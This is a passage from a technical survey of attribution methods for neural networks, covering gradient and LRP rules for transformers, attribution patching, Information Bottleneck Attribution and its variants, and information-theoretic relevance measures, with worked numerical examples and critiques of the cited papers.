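Here the b_j are the constants, or biases, in the network's layers. The equation holds for ReLU networks because, near almost any input, each computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Skip connections preserve this property because adding two such functions gives another. Batch normalisation in a trained network also preserves it, since it only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers. However, merging a batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it changes some LRP scores, even though the network still computes the same function. The usual remedy is to merge the layers before computing any scores.

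Transformers, the networks behind language models, break the property because they multiply and divide signals that all depend on the input. In an attention layer, each token (a word or part of a word) computes a query, and the layer compares it with a key from every token. A softmax converts the results into weights, and the output is a weighted average of the tokens' values:

O = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d) · V

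where d is the length of a key. The weights and the values both depend on the input, and Gradient × Input counts such a product twice. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), the output is 6 but the scores are 6 and 6.

Division has the opposite effect. For x1/x2 at (6, 3), the output is 2, but the scores are 2 and −2, which add up to zero. Layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation, causes similar cancellation in every transformer block that uses it. Doubling the activations hardly changes the result, so the derivative in that direction is close to zero and the Gradient × Input scores add up to almost zero.

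Gated activations such as GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. SiLU turns −2 into −0.24, but Gradient × Input gives 0.18, which has the opposite sign. The gradients are correct, but the scores no longer add up to the output, so a Gradient × Input score in a transformer means something different from one in a ReLU network.

LibraGrad restores the balance by changing the backward pass. It treats attention weights, gates and the denominators of layer normalisation as constants, and halves the gradient of each branch where two branches multiply. The prediction and the amount of computation stay the same. Mehri and colleagues tested this on the vision transformer ViT-B by hiding the highest-scoring parts of each image first and measuring how much accuracy fell. One method they tested was FullGrad+, which adds up Gradient × Input scores from all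 layers and biases. Its result, averaged over four datasets, rose from 48.1 to 62.8, compared with 26.9 for random scores. Gradient × Input itself rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on a set of X-rays it fell from 25.5 to 21.6. The improvement is large for some methods, but the paper's word "universal" is too strong.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) start from a similar idea in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*. They write the network as f(x) = W(x)·x and hold the matrix W(x) fixed in the backward pass. Replacing gradients this way gave better results in 46 of 60 comparisons. However, two of their three networks were convolutional, where the fixed-matrix score equals the gradient, so the difference there came from a further step that softens the on–off switching of rectifiers.

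### Competing rules for attention

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the attention weights in the explanation. Their method splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product and uses this rule for the softmax:

R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i · Σ_j R′_j)

where x_i is a logit, s_i its softmax output and R′ the relevance that arrives from above. The rule comes from a linear approximation of the softmax at the current input. A hidden constant absorbs the relevance that the logits do not receive, on the grounds that a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies rules of this family to models that process images and text, and passes relevance through normalisation layers unchanged.

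The softmax rule's scores can also change when the same constant is added to every logit, even though the softmax output stays the same. For example, if the logits are 2 and 0, and the first output receives a relevance of 1 and the second receives none, the rule gives the logits scores of 0.24 and 0. Adding 5 to both logits changes the scores to 0.83 and −0.60.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the product rule violates implementation invariance too. Its example is x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, the rule's equal split gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 8 in both cases.

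Next, You and colleagues built two attention networks without a softmax, which shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. On small images of digits, the two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores had a correlation of 1. The researchers also compared both methods with leave-one-out, a direct test that measures the change in output after removing one feature. Although integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, and AttnLRP's correlation was close to zero.

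An older rule, CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants, as LibraGrad does. In BERT, a language model, CP-LRP's scores for film-review sentences had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. In the ViT-B test by Mehri's group, AttnLRP did better, with 40.6 against 33.9 for CP-LRP. No rule for attention has been best across models and tests, so anyone who applies LRP to a new architecture still has to choose one.

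Myana and colleagues avoid the choice by using exact gradients, so their method works with any differentiable model. They suggest that LibraGrad could supply it with corrected gradients but leave that combination to future work.

### Scores on different scales

The gradient at a hidden layer is a product of the derivatives of all later layers, so small effects at each layer compound with depth. Over 50 layers, shrinking the gradient by 10% per layer reduces it to 0.5% of its original size, while enlarging it by 10% per layer makes it 117 times as large. Skip connections reduce the shrinkage because the derivative of each block becomes 1 plus another term, and the 1 passes the gradient on at full size.

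The scale of the gradients at a hidden layer can also differ between two networks that compute the same function, as in the earlier example of f(x) = 6x. Multiplying each gradient by its activation solves this problem, because both networks then give a hidden-layer score of 6x.

This product does not make scores comparable across models, because a network with larger logits still gets larger scores. Explaining the probability instead shrinks the scores for confident predictions, because the probability saturates. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the gap between the logits. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, which is about 25 times smaller. Many programs scale each map to a fixed maximum or total, which makes maps look comparable but hides whether the evidence was strong or weak.

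### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers who study language models often want scores for internal components. They run the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copy one activation from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. Each swap requires another run, which is expensive for a model with many thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates the effect with a gradient:

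change in output ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

where a is the original activation and a′ its replacement. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between a and a′, which is far from true when a softmax is saturated. Suppose a token can attend to two words, and the first word's logit is 8 higher than the second's, so its attention weight is 0.9997. If swapping a key changes the gap from 8 to −2, the weight drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The gradient estimate of this change is −0.0034, about 260 times too small, so a researcher would probably conclude that the key does not matter.

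Kramár and colleagues identified saturated attention as a major source of such misses in their 2024 paper on AtP*, a corrected form of attribution patching. One remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly with the new key and use the gradient only for the layers after it. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the model again. Treating the attention weights as constants improves maps of the input, but it would make these misses worse. Every query and key would get a score of exactly zero, so the scores couldn't identify the components that direct attention.

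Gradient estimates remain in use because exact tests take so much computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's weights into components and uses gradients to estimate which ones matter for each input. An exact calculation would need a forward pass for every possible combination of removed components. The paper's experiments cover only toy models, and it lists better attributions among the next steps.

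### Is stability a property of the network?

If scores depend on both the network and the backward rule, a claim that an architecture has "stable explanations" may hold for only one method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that such claims are invalid unless researchers check several methods or limit the claim to the one they used.

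The evidence comes from three convolutional networks that classify chest X-rays. The researchers compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM that weight the gradients differently. Their main measure was overlap, which is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in at least one. They also reported the correlation between the two maps.

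| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the highest overlap when LayerCAM produces the maps, and DenseNet201 has the highest when Grad-CAM++ does. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, so the change is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting call it. They also use "stability" in an unusual sense, to describe how maps hold up under fine-tuning rather than under small changes to the input. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so a different map may correctly reflect a different computation.

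Their conclusion looks too narrow given the correlations. ResNet50V2 is the least stable network by overlap but, with both attribution methods, the most stable by correlation. Overlap counts every pixel above a threshold equally, so it gives higher scores to maps that highlight large areas. Two maps that each cover 90% of an image must overlap by at least 0.8, even if their peaks are in different places. Any claim about stability therefore needs to specify the measure as well as the network and the attribution method.

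## How does an information bottleneck assign bits to parts of an input?

Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA) works in the forward pass, so it needs no rule for dividing relevance at each type of layer. Schulz and colleagues keep the trained network's weights fixed and search for the most noise they can add to one hidden layer while the network still predicts the chosen class.

### Replacing features with noise

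The user first chooses a layer whose grid positions still correspond to regions of the image. Later layers have coarser grids, which make the map blurrier. Schulz and colleagues use conv3_4 in ResNet-50 and conv4_1 in VGG-16. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each of these layers produces 512 channels of 28 × 28 numbers, or 401,408 features.

The user then runs ordinary images through the network and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature. According to the IBA software's documentation, 10,000 images usually give decent estimates, and the worked example on the IBA project page uses 5,000. This step is needed only once per network and layer.

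To explain a particular image, IBA takes its feature map R and replaces it with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise and λ is the mask, which contains one number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The noise for each feature follows a normal distribution with that feature's own μ and σ. At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. Suppose a feature has μ = 1 and σ = 2, and its value for this image is 5. With λ = 0.5, Z is 2.5 plus half of a random draw, so it averages 3 and has a standard deviation of 1.

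IBA reduces the signal as it adds noise because later layers work properly only on values in their usual range. Adding noise to the full signal would make the features vary too much, and setting them to zero could be just as unnatural. However, the mixture Z matches the original features' mean and variance only approximately. Schulz and colleagues note that the mask and the signal both depend on the image, so a correlation between them can shift the mean and variance of Z. The variance changes even with a fixed mask, since an equal mixture of two independent quantities with the same variance has half that variance.

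### An upper bound on the information

IBA penalises I(R;Z), the information that the noisy features retain about the original ones. As an average KL divergence, this is

I(R;Z) = E_R[ D(P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z)) ]

where E_R means the average over feature maps. P(Z|R) is the distribution of Z for one particular feature map, and its only randomness comes from the noise. P(Z) is the distribution over all images, and computing it would require an intractable integral over every feature map the network can produce. Schulz and colleagues replace P(Z) with a simpler distribution, Q(Z), in which every feature is normally distributed with its own μ and σ and is independent of all the others.

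The effect of this replacement becomes clear after multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm:

log( p(z|r) / p(z) ) = log( p(z|r) / q(z) ) − log( p(z) / q(z) )

Averaging both sides over images and noise turns each logarithm on the right into a KL divergence:

I(R;Z) = E_R[ D(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z)) ] − D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term cannot make the result smaller. The remaining expression, the information loss L_I, is therefore an upper bound on I(R;Z). If L_I is zero, the true mutual information is zero too, which is the basis of the guarantee about regions with a score of zero.

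The bound L_I can be close to the true mutual information or far above it. For one normally distributed feature with λ = 0.5, L_I is 0.44 nats and the true value is 0.35. For two features that always have the same value, L_I doubles to 0.89 nats, but the true value rises only to 0.55, because the second noisy copy mostly repeats the first. For 64 identical features, L_I is 28 nats and the true value is 2.1. Real features are rarely identical, but neighbouring ones are often correlated. Schulz and colleagues accept that the independence assumption generally fails and point out that L_I can only overestimate the mutual information.

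### The score of one feature

For a feature with value r, the noisy version Z follows a normal distribution with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The KL divergence from one normal distribution to another has a simple formula, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, give as

D = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

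Here σ₁ is (1 − λ)σ, σ₂ is σ, and the two means differ by λ(r − μ). Writing z for (r − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the feature and its mean, gives

D = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²z²] − ½

The feature in the earlier example has z = 2. With λ = 0.5, its score is 0.693 + ½(0.25 + 1) − ½ = 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. With λ = 0, the score is 0 + ½(1 + 0) − ½ = 0, whatever the value of z. The table gives scores in bits for other masks.

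| λ | Feature at its mean (z = 0) | Feature two standard deviations away (z = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 8.75 |

The score grows without limit as λ approaches 1, since an exact real number carries unlimited information. A feature at its mean also gets a positive score because, with less noise, the signal shows more precisely that the value is average. Two features with the same λ have the same relative noise but can have different scores, such as 0.46 and 1.18 bits, so Sarpong and Commey's description of IBA's attribution as the noise scale at each location is a simplification.

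To make the map, IBA adds the scores of all channels at each position and enlarges the 28 × 28 grid to image size by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The software computes the scores in nats and converts the finished map to bits. Schulz and colleagues give their colour scales in bits per input pixel. Each grid position covers 64 pixels, so if the enlargement preserves the total, a score of 3 bits per pixel corresponds to 192 bits at that position, or about 0.4 bits per channel.

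### Fitting the mask to one image

The formula gives a score for any mask, so IBA also needs a way to choose one. The main version, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, searches for the mask that minimises

L = L_CE + β·L_I

for the image in question. L_CE is the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target class. It is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Without the information term, the search would have no reason to add noise, except where noise happens to help the target class.

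IBA replaces I(Y;Z), the information about the label in the original information bottleneck objective, with the cross-entropy. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) justify this substitution in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* by noting that the negative cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(Y;Z). Reducing the cross-entropy therefore raises this bound.

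Zhang and colleagues also argue that, for a single image and its close neighbours, minimising the cross-entropy maximises I(Y;Z) itself. Their proof assumes that all the neighbours have the same label. But the label is then certain within that set, and I(Y;Z) is zero for every mask, so the proof adds little and the lower bound is the better justification.

L_I is a sum over hundreds of thousands of features and is usually several orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy. Schulz and colleagues therefore express β as a multiple of 1/k, where k is the number of features. With their preferred β of 10/k, the penalty is ten times the average information per feature. The software divides by k internally, so its default β is 10.

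The search does not adjust λ directly. Each λ is the sigmoid of an unrestricted number α,

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α))

which keeps it between 0 and 1. Every α starts at 5, so every λ starts at 0.993 and the network behaves almost exactly as it did without the bottleneck. The formula gives an average of 5.0 nats per feature at this point, so with β = 10/k the penalty starts at about 50. If the network gives the target class a probability of 0.76, the cross-entropy is only 0.27. The information term therefore dominates at first, and the cross-entropy starts to matter when the noise begins to damage the prediction.

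The search takes ten steps with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, at a learning rate of 1. At each step the program makes ten copies of the image and adds different noise to each, so that a single noise sample doesn't determine the direction. Making a map therefore requires running the network on 100 noisy copies, which is comparable to SmoothGrad. The program also blurs the mask slightly during the search, because otherwise a grid pattern can appear in it. Schulz and colleagues used a grid search to find the settings that gave the best results on a degradation test, which removes image regions in order of their scores.

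The high learning rate matters because the search has only ten steps. An Adam step typically changes each parameter by no more than roughly the learning rate, so the search can take α from 5 to about −5 and λ from 0.993 to about 0.007. *TIB* (2026), which applies a bottleneck to networks that match images with captions, describes its training as the same as in the original IBA but uses five copies and a learning rate of 0.01. If its α also started at 5, ten steps would barely change λ, although *TIB* constructs its bottleneck differently and may use a different starting value. Two maps labelled "IBA" can therefore come from quite different searches.

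### The Readout Bottleneck

The Per-Sample Bottleneck searches for a mask from scratch for every image. Schulz and colleagues also developed the Readout Bottleneck, in which a second network learns to predict the mask. They borrowed the idea from research on predicting where people look in a picture.

The image first passes through the original network without noise, and the program collects feature maps from several depths. For ResNet-50, it uses five, ranging from an early layer to the final classification layer. The program resizes them to the grid of the bottleneck layer and passes them to the readout network, which has three convolutional layers and returns the mask. Each convolution takes input from a single grid position, but the features from later layers summarise large parts of the image, so the mask can still depend on context.

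During training, the image passes through the original network a second time, this time with the predicted noise, and the program adjusts the readout network to reduce the same loss L while the original network's weights stay fixed. Schulz and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet training set with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16 images. They report 20 passes through the data in the main text but 10 in the appendix.

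Once the readout network is trained, a new image needs one ordinary forward pass and a quick calculation, which would help someone who wants maps for a million images. But the readout network receives no target class, so a user cannot ask which parts of a picture support "dog" and then which parts support "cat". It also needs validation of its own, an objection that Sarpong and Commey raise against an earlier method that trains a network to predict masks. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the Per-Sample Bottleneck, which performed better in their tests and needs only the means and variances of the features.

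### The effect of β

Schulz and colleagues measured how β changes the amount of information and the accuracy of ResNet-50 with the bottleneck in place. Without a bottleneck, the network's top-1 accuracy (the proportion of images for which the correct class gets the highest probability) was 0.760.

| β | Information per feature, Per-Sample | Top-1 accuracy, Per-Sample | Information per feature, Readout | Top-1 accuracy, Readout |
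|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 1.000 | 1.822 | 0.761 |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 0.963 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 1.000 | 0.222 | 0.735 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 0.984 | 0.079 | 0.660 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 0.427 | 0.023 | 0.302 |

The information values are safest to use for comparisons within the table, because one reported value doesn't match the formula. For the starting mask, with α = 5, Schulz and colleagues report 2.5 per feature, but the formula gives 5.0 nats, or 7.2 bits. They do not explain the difference.

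With the Per-Sample Bottleneck, noise raised the accuracy from 0.760 to 0.984 at β = 10/k. The search for each mask uses the correct label, so it can turn a wrong prediction into a right one by adding noise to features that support other classes, which Schulz and colleagues call negative evidence. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't mean that IBA improves the classifier. The Readout Bottleneck predicts its mask without the label, and its accuracy at the same β was 0.660.

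The increase in accuracy makes some maps harder to interpret. ResNet-50 originally misclassified 24% of the images, and at β = 10/k the bottleneck corrected most of these errors. For a corrected image, the map shows which features are enough for the correct label after the noise has removed evidence for other classes, but not why the original network chose another label. To find that out, a user can set the target to the class the network originally predicted.

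At β = 100/k, the penalty is so high that the search also discards evidence for the correct class, and accuracy falls to 0.427. At 1000/k and above, no information remains, the probability of the correct class is zero and the map is uniform. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) objects that the choice of β can lead to entirely different explanations. That is certainly true at the extremes, but for ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues found that the maps at 0.1/k and 1/k looked similar, although more information got through at 0.1/k. A moderate change in β may therefore alter the number of bits more than the shape of the map.

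The penalty also affects images with redundant evidence. Suppose a picture shows two dogs, and the network gives the class "dog" a probability of 0.95 if it sees either one alone and 0.99 if it sees both. If the information from each dog adds 0.1 to the penalty, the loss plus the penalty is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 with both dogs and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 with one. The search will therefore remove the information from one dog, although the original network may have used both. Schulz and colleagues warn that this can happen in images with several objects of the same class.

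Khakzar and colleagues consider this a problem for chest X-rays, because a doctor wants to see every sign of disease. They propose Inverse IBA, which looks for the features whose removal destroys the prediction. It keeps the information penalty but computes the cross-entropy with the mask reversed,

Z_inv = λε + (1 − λ)R

and tries to make this cross-entropy as large as possible. A high λ now adds noise to the classifier's input, so every region that could support the prediction needs a high λ. In one X-ray with severity grades for six regions of the lungs, ordinary IBA highlighted two regions with the highest grade, 3. Inverse IBA highlighted all the regions with that grade and one with a grade of 1. The two methods answer different questions, about what is enough for a prediction and what can contribute to it, and a map should come with a note of which one produced it.

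### What Zhang's team found wrong with the hidden-layer version

IBA measures information in a hidden layer, but users usually want scores for the input. Zhang and colleagues developed InputIBA to measure information at the input.

One problem is the error in the upper bound. Zhang and colleagues consider the distribution Q(Z) reasonable in deep layers but increasingly inaccurate towards the input, where it leads to a larger overestimate of the information. This may be because features near the input closely resemble their neighbours, much like the 64 identical features in the earlier calculation. The overestimate raises the information penalty for keeping any region, so the search adds too much noise. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by moving the bottleneck in VGG-16 from conv4_1 back to conv1_1, the first layer, for a photograph of a broom. The broom gradually disappears from the map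 as the information spreads evenly over the image.

Their other reason is that enlarging the hidden layer's 28 × 28 grid to the size of the image assigns information to pixels that may not have supplied it, because each position in the grid depends on a wide area of pixels. In the broom photograph, some of the information went to a dustbin and to areas around the edge. The project page, CAMP-eXplain-AI's *InputIBA*, also attributes blurry and inaccurate maps to interpolation. Together, the two problems leave no good layer to choose, because an early layer worsens the overestimate and a late one worsens the blur.

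Khakzar and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, Multi-layer IBA, which runs IBA at several depths, thresholds each map to black and white, and keeps only the pixels highlighted in all of them. Early layers provide sharp outlines, and deep layers remove regions that early layers highlight by mistake. The combined map no longer gives a number of bits for each pixel.

Zhang's team bases part of its criticism on the claim that IBA averages the mask λ over the channels, whereas Schulz and colleagues sum the KL divergence. The difference can be large. If one channel out of 512 has λ = 0.99 and z = 2 and the rest have λ = 0, the average mask is 0.002, which looks negligible, but the sum is 8.75 bits. The team's other objections, to the independence assumption and to interpolation, apply either way.

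Zhang and colleagues also say the interpolation is reasonable only for convolutional networks. They tested IBA on a four-layer recurrent network trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and treated the score at each hidden position as the score of the corresponding word. IBA gave almost every word in their example a high score. A recurrent network reads words in order and carries a summary forward, so a hidden position represents many words besides its own.

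*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied IBA beyond convolutional networks, to transformer language models. These models keep a separate list of numbers for every token at each layer, so IBA needs no interpolation there. But attention mixes information between tokens, so a score at a deep layer corresponds only loosely to the original word.

### Moving the bottleneck to the input

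InputIBA uses a deep layer, where Q(Z) is more accurate, to guide a bottleneck at the input. It has three stages.

The first stage is ordinary IBA. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues place the bottleneck at conv4_1 and use a β of 10, a learning rate of 1 and ten steps, as in the original. This produces a mask λ* and noisy hidden features Z*, which keep the information necessary for the prediction.

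The second stage looks for noise at the input that would have the same effect on the hidden layer. The noisy image is

Z_G = λ_G·I + (1 − λ_G)·ε_G

where I is the image and λ_G is a mask with one value for every input feature. The program adjusts λ_G, along with the mean and spread of the noise ε_G, until the hidden features produced by Z_G have nearly the same distribution as Z*. To compare the distributions, it trains a small second network, the discriminator, to tell samples of the two apart, while the mask and noise change to make that harder. This is the arrangement in a generative adversarial network. The discriminator for images has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and it learns from 200 samples of Z*.

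The mask λ_G marks pixels that correspond to useful hidden features, but some of them may still be unnecessary for the prediction. In the third stage, the program therefore adds a final mask Λ, with

Z_I = Λ·Z_G + (1 − Λ)·ε

and again minimises cross-entropy plus β times an information term, with β = 20 and 60 steps. The information term for one input feature is

D = ln( (1 − λ_G·Λ) / (1 − Λ) ) + [ (1 − Λ)² + z²·(Λ − λ_G·Λ)² ] / ( 2·(1 − λ_G·Λ)² ) − ½

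where z is again the number of standard deviations from the mean. When λ_G = 0, this is exactly IBA's formula. When λ_G = 1, it is zero for any Λ below 1, so the feature can pass for free. With Λ = 0.5 and z = 2, the cost is 1.18 bits at λ_G = 0 but only 0.04 bits at λ_G = 0.9.

The second stage thus lowers the penalty on pixels that the deep layer needs. This avoids the broom problem, because the penalty no longer treats every pixel equally. However, the information term cannot serve as a relevance score, since it is lowest for the pixels with the strongest evidence of relevance. Zhang and colleagues use the final mask Λ* as the attribution map. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so although InputIBA has finer resolution than IBA, its scores are no longer measured in bits. The formula also treats the noise in Z_G and the newly added noise as the same random draw. With independent draws, the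 combined noise would have a smaller variance and the penalties would be different.

For the film reviews, InputIBA placed the final mask on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words at the network's input. It highlighted relevant words, while IBA had highlighted nearly all of them. InputIBA is less dependent on architecture than IBA in that the hidden layer does not need the same layout as the input, because the second stage compares distributions instead of enlarging a grid. The user still has to choose a hidden layer, two values of β and a discriminator suited to the type of data, and a mistake in the first stage can carry over into the later ones.

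The extra stages also take time. On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, one map for VGG-16 takes 24 seconds, so 1,000 images would take almost seven hours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow and complex, but suggest that speed may not matter for many uses. That is reasonable for a doctor examining one scan, but less so for a researcher looking for patterns across a whole dataset.

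## What other measures express relevance as information?

IBA scores a region by the information that must pass through a noisy layer. Other measures use information theory to compare predictions with and without a feature, to choose a small set of features, or to estimate how much of a word a hidden layer still encodes. A toy classifier of film reviews illustrates the differences. It gives the class "positive" a probability of 0.9 if the review contains "superb", "moving" or both, and 0.1 otherwise. The review to be explained contains both words.

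### Prediction difference

In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed scoring a feature by how much the log probability of a class falls when the feature is missing:

score_i = log₂ p(y|x) − log₂ p(y|x without feature i)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the score is 1 bit, because the probability has halved. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 also scores 1 bit, although the classifier would not choose this class at either probability.

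The score grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.009 scores 6.6 bits, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.00009 scores 13.3 bits. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko avoid infinite scores by replacing each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. With two classes and 1,000 training examples, a fall from 0.9 to 0 then scores 9.8 bits. With a million examples it scores 19.8 bits, so the highest scores partly reflect the size of the training set.

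Most classifiers cannot run with a feature missing, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko average the prediction over the feature's possible values, weighted by how common each value is in the training data. These weights ignore the other features, so the average can include combinations that never occur. If the weights took the other features into account and the classifier's probabilities were accurate, the average score over all inputs would be I(Y;X_i|X_rest), the information that feature i adds about Y beyond what the other features provide.

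They also proposed a version based on odds, called the weight of evidence. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the odds fall from 9 to 0.82, which gives a score of 3.46 bits. For a network with two classes, this score is the change in the difference between the two logits, divided by 0.69 to convert nats to bits, so a score in bits can be an ordinary logit score in another unit.

In the toy classifier, removing either "superb" or "moving" alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both words score 0 bits. Removing both lowers the log probability by 3.17 bits. A measure that removes one feature at a time therefore misses evidence when another feature duplicates it.

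### Shapley values of log loss and entropy

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, handle duplicates by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. In the toy classifier, whichever word comes first adds 3.17 bits to the log probability and the other adds nothing, so each word scores 1.58 bits. The scores always add up to the total change.

Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied this idea to whole datasets in 2020, in a method called SAGE. If the loss is log loss (cross-entropy) and the model is ideal, the value of a set of features is its mutual information with the label. SAGE then gives each feature a share of the information that all the features provide together. With a real model, a feature that makes predictions worse can have a negative score.

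In 2023, David Watson's group used the entropy of the predicted distribution instead, to show which features made the model more or less certain. In the toy classifier, the entropy is 0.47 bits at probabilities of both 0.1 and 0.9, so both words score zero, although together they reverse the prediction. These scores are correct for uncertainty, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know why the model classified the review as positive.

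Shapley values also don't show whether features duplicate or depend on each other. If another classifier gave a probability of 0.9 only when "not" and "bad" both appeared, and 0.1 otherwise, those words would also score 1.58 bits each. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews partial information decomposition, which separates redundant information from unique information and from synergy, the information available only from a combination. It lists the number of combinations as an open problem. Shapley values have a similar problem. A review with 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets, so programs usually estimate the scores from a random sample.

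### Choosing a small set of features

L2X, a method developed by Jianbo Chen, Le Song, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan in 2018, trains a network called the selector to choose a fixed number of features for each input, such as ten words from a review. The chosen set X_S should have as much mutual information as possible with the explained model's output Y. Because this is too hard to compute directly, L2X trains a second network, the predictor, to guess the output from the chosen features alone. Its success gives a lower bound:

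I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y|X_S)]

Here q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the model's actual output. H(Y) is the same for every selection, so training only needs to raise the other term. The method requires only the outputs of the model being explained. Once the selector is trained, explaining a new input takes a single pass through the selector. But the bits describe the selected features as a group, averaged over many inputs, and individual words don't receive scores in bits.

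Neil Jethani and colleagues objected in 2021 that the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. For example, it could always pick one of ten black pixels in the corner of a picture of a handwritten digit, the first for a 0, the second for a 1 and so on. The predictor could then learn to identify the digit from the position of the chosen pixel. With ten equally common digits, the bound would reach its maximum of 3.32 bits, although these pixels are black in every picture.

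The mutual information in this example is real, because the selector used the whole image to choose the pixels, but it comes from the pixels' positions rather than their contents. Jethani's team proposed REAL-X, which trains the predictor on randomly chosen sets of features, so the positions cannot become a code. A black corner pixel would then not help the predictor identify the digit, and the selector would have to find pixels that distinguish the digits.

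Rate-distortion explanations, introduced by Jan Macdonald's group in 2019, look for the smallest set of features that keeps the model's score nearly constant when all the other features take random values. The distortion for a set S is

D(S) = ½ · E[(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²]

where Φ is the model's score and y is an input that shares the features in S with x and is random elsewhere. If "superb" and "moving" each appear independently in half of all reviews, the distortion is 0.08 with neither word fixed and 0 with either one fixed. A single word is therefore enough, and the method has no reason to prefer one over the other.

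In Shannon's rate-distortion theory, the rate is the number of bits needed to describe a signal to a given accuracy. Here the rate is the number of features in S, so a rate-distortion explanation doesn't measure relevance in bits, despite its name. Macdonald's group proved that even finding a set close to the smallest possible size is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their practical version gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and penalises the sum of the weights. The weights resemble IBA's mask, but the penalty is based on the number of features rather than the amount of information.

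### Noise tolerance

Guan and colleagues measure how much of each word a hidden state still encodes, whereas selection methods and Shapley values explain the output. The mutual information between the sentence X and the hidden state S is H(X) − H(X|S), and H(X) is fixed, so they estimate H(X|S), the information the layer has discarded. Wen and colleagues note that the mutual information between a continuous input and the output of a deterministic network can be infinite. A finite score therefore depends on treating very similar hidden states as the same.

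Guan's team adds normally distributed noise to each word's embedding and looks for the largest amounts that leave the hidden state almost unchanged. It does this by minimising

L(σ) = −Σ log σ_i + (1/(Kλ)) · E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / σ_S²

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the noise on word i, K is the number of values in each embedding, s is the original hidden state and Φ(x̃) is the hidden state for the noisy sentence. The variance of the hidden state, σ_S², sets the scale, and λ sets the balance between adding noise and preserving the hidden state. The score of a word is the entropy of its noise:

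H_i = K·log σ_i + (K/2)·log(2πe)

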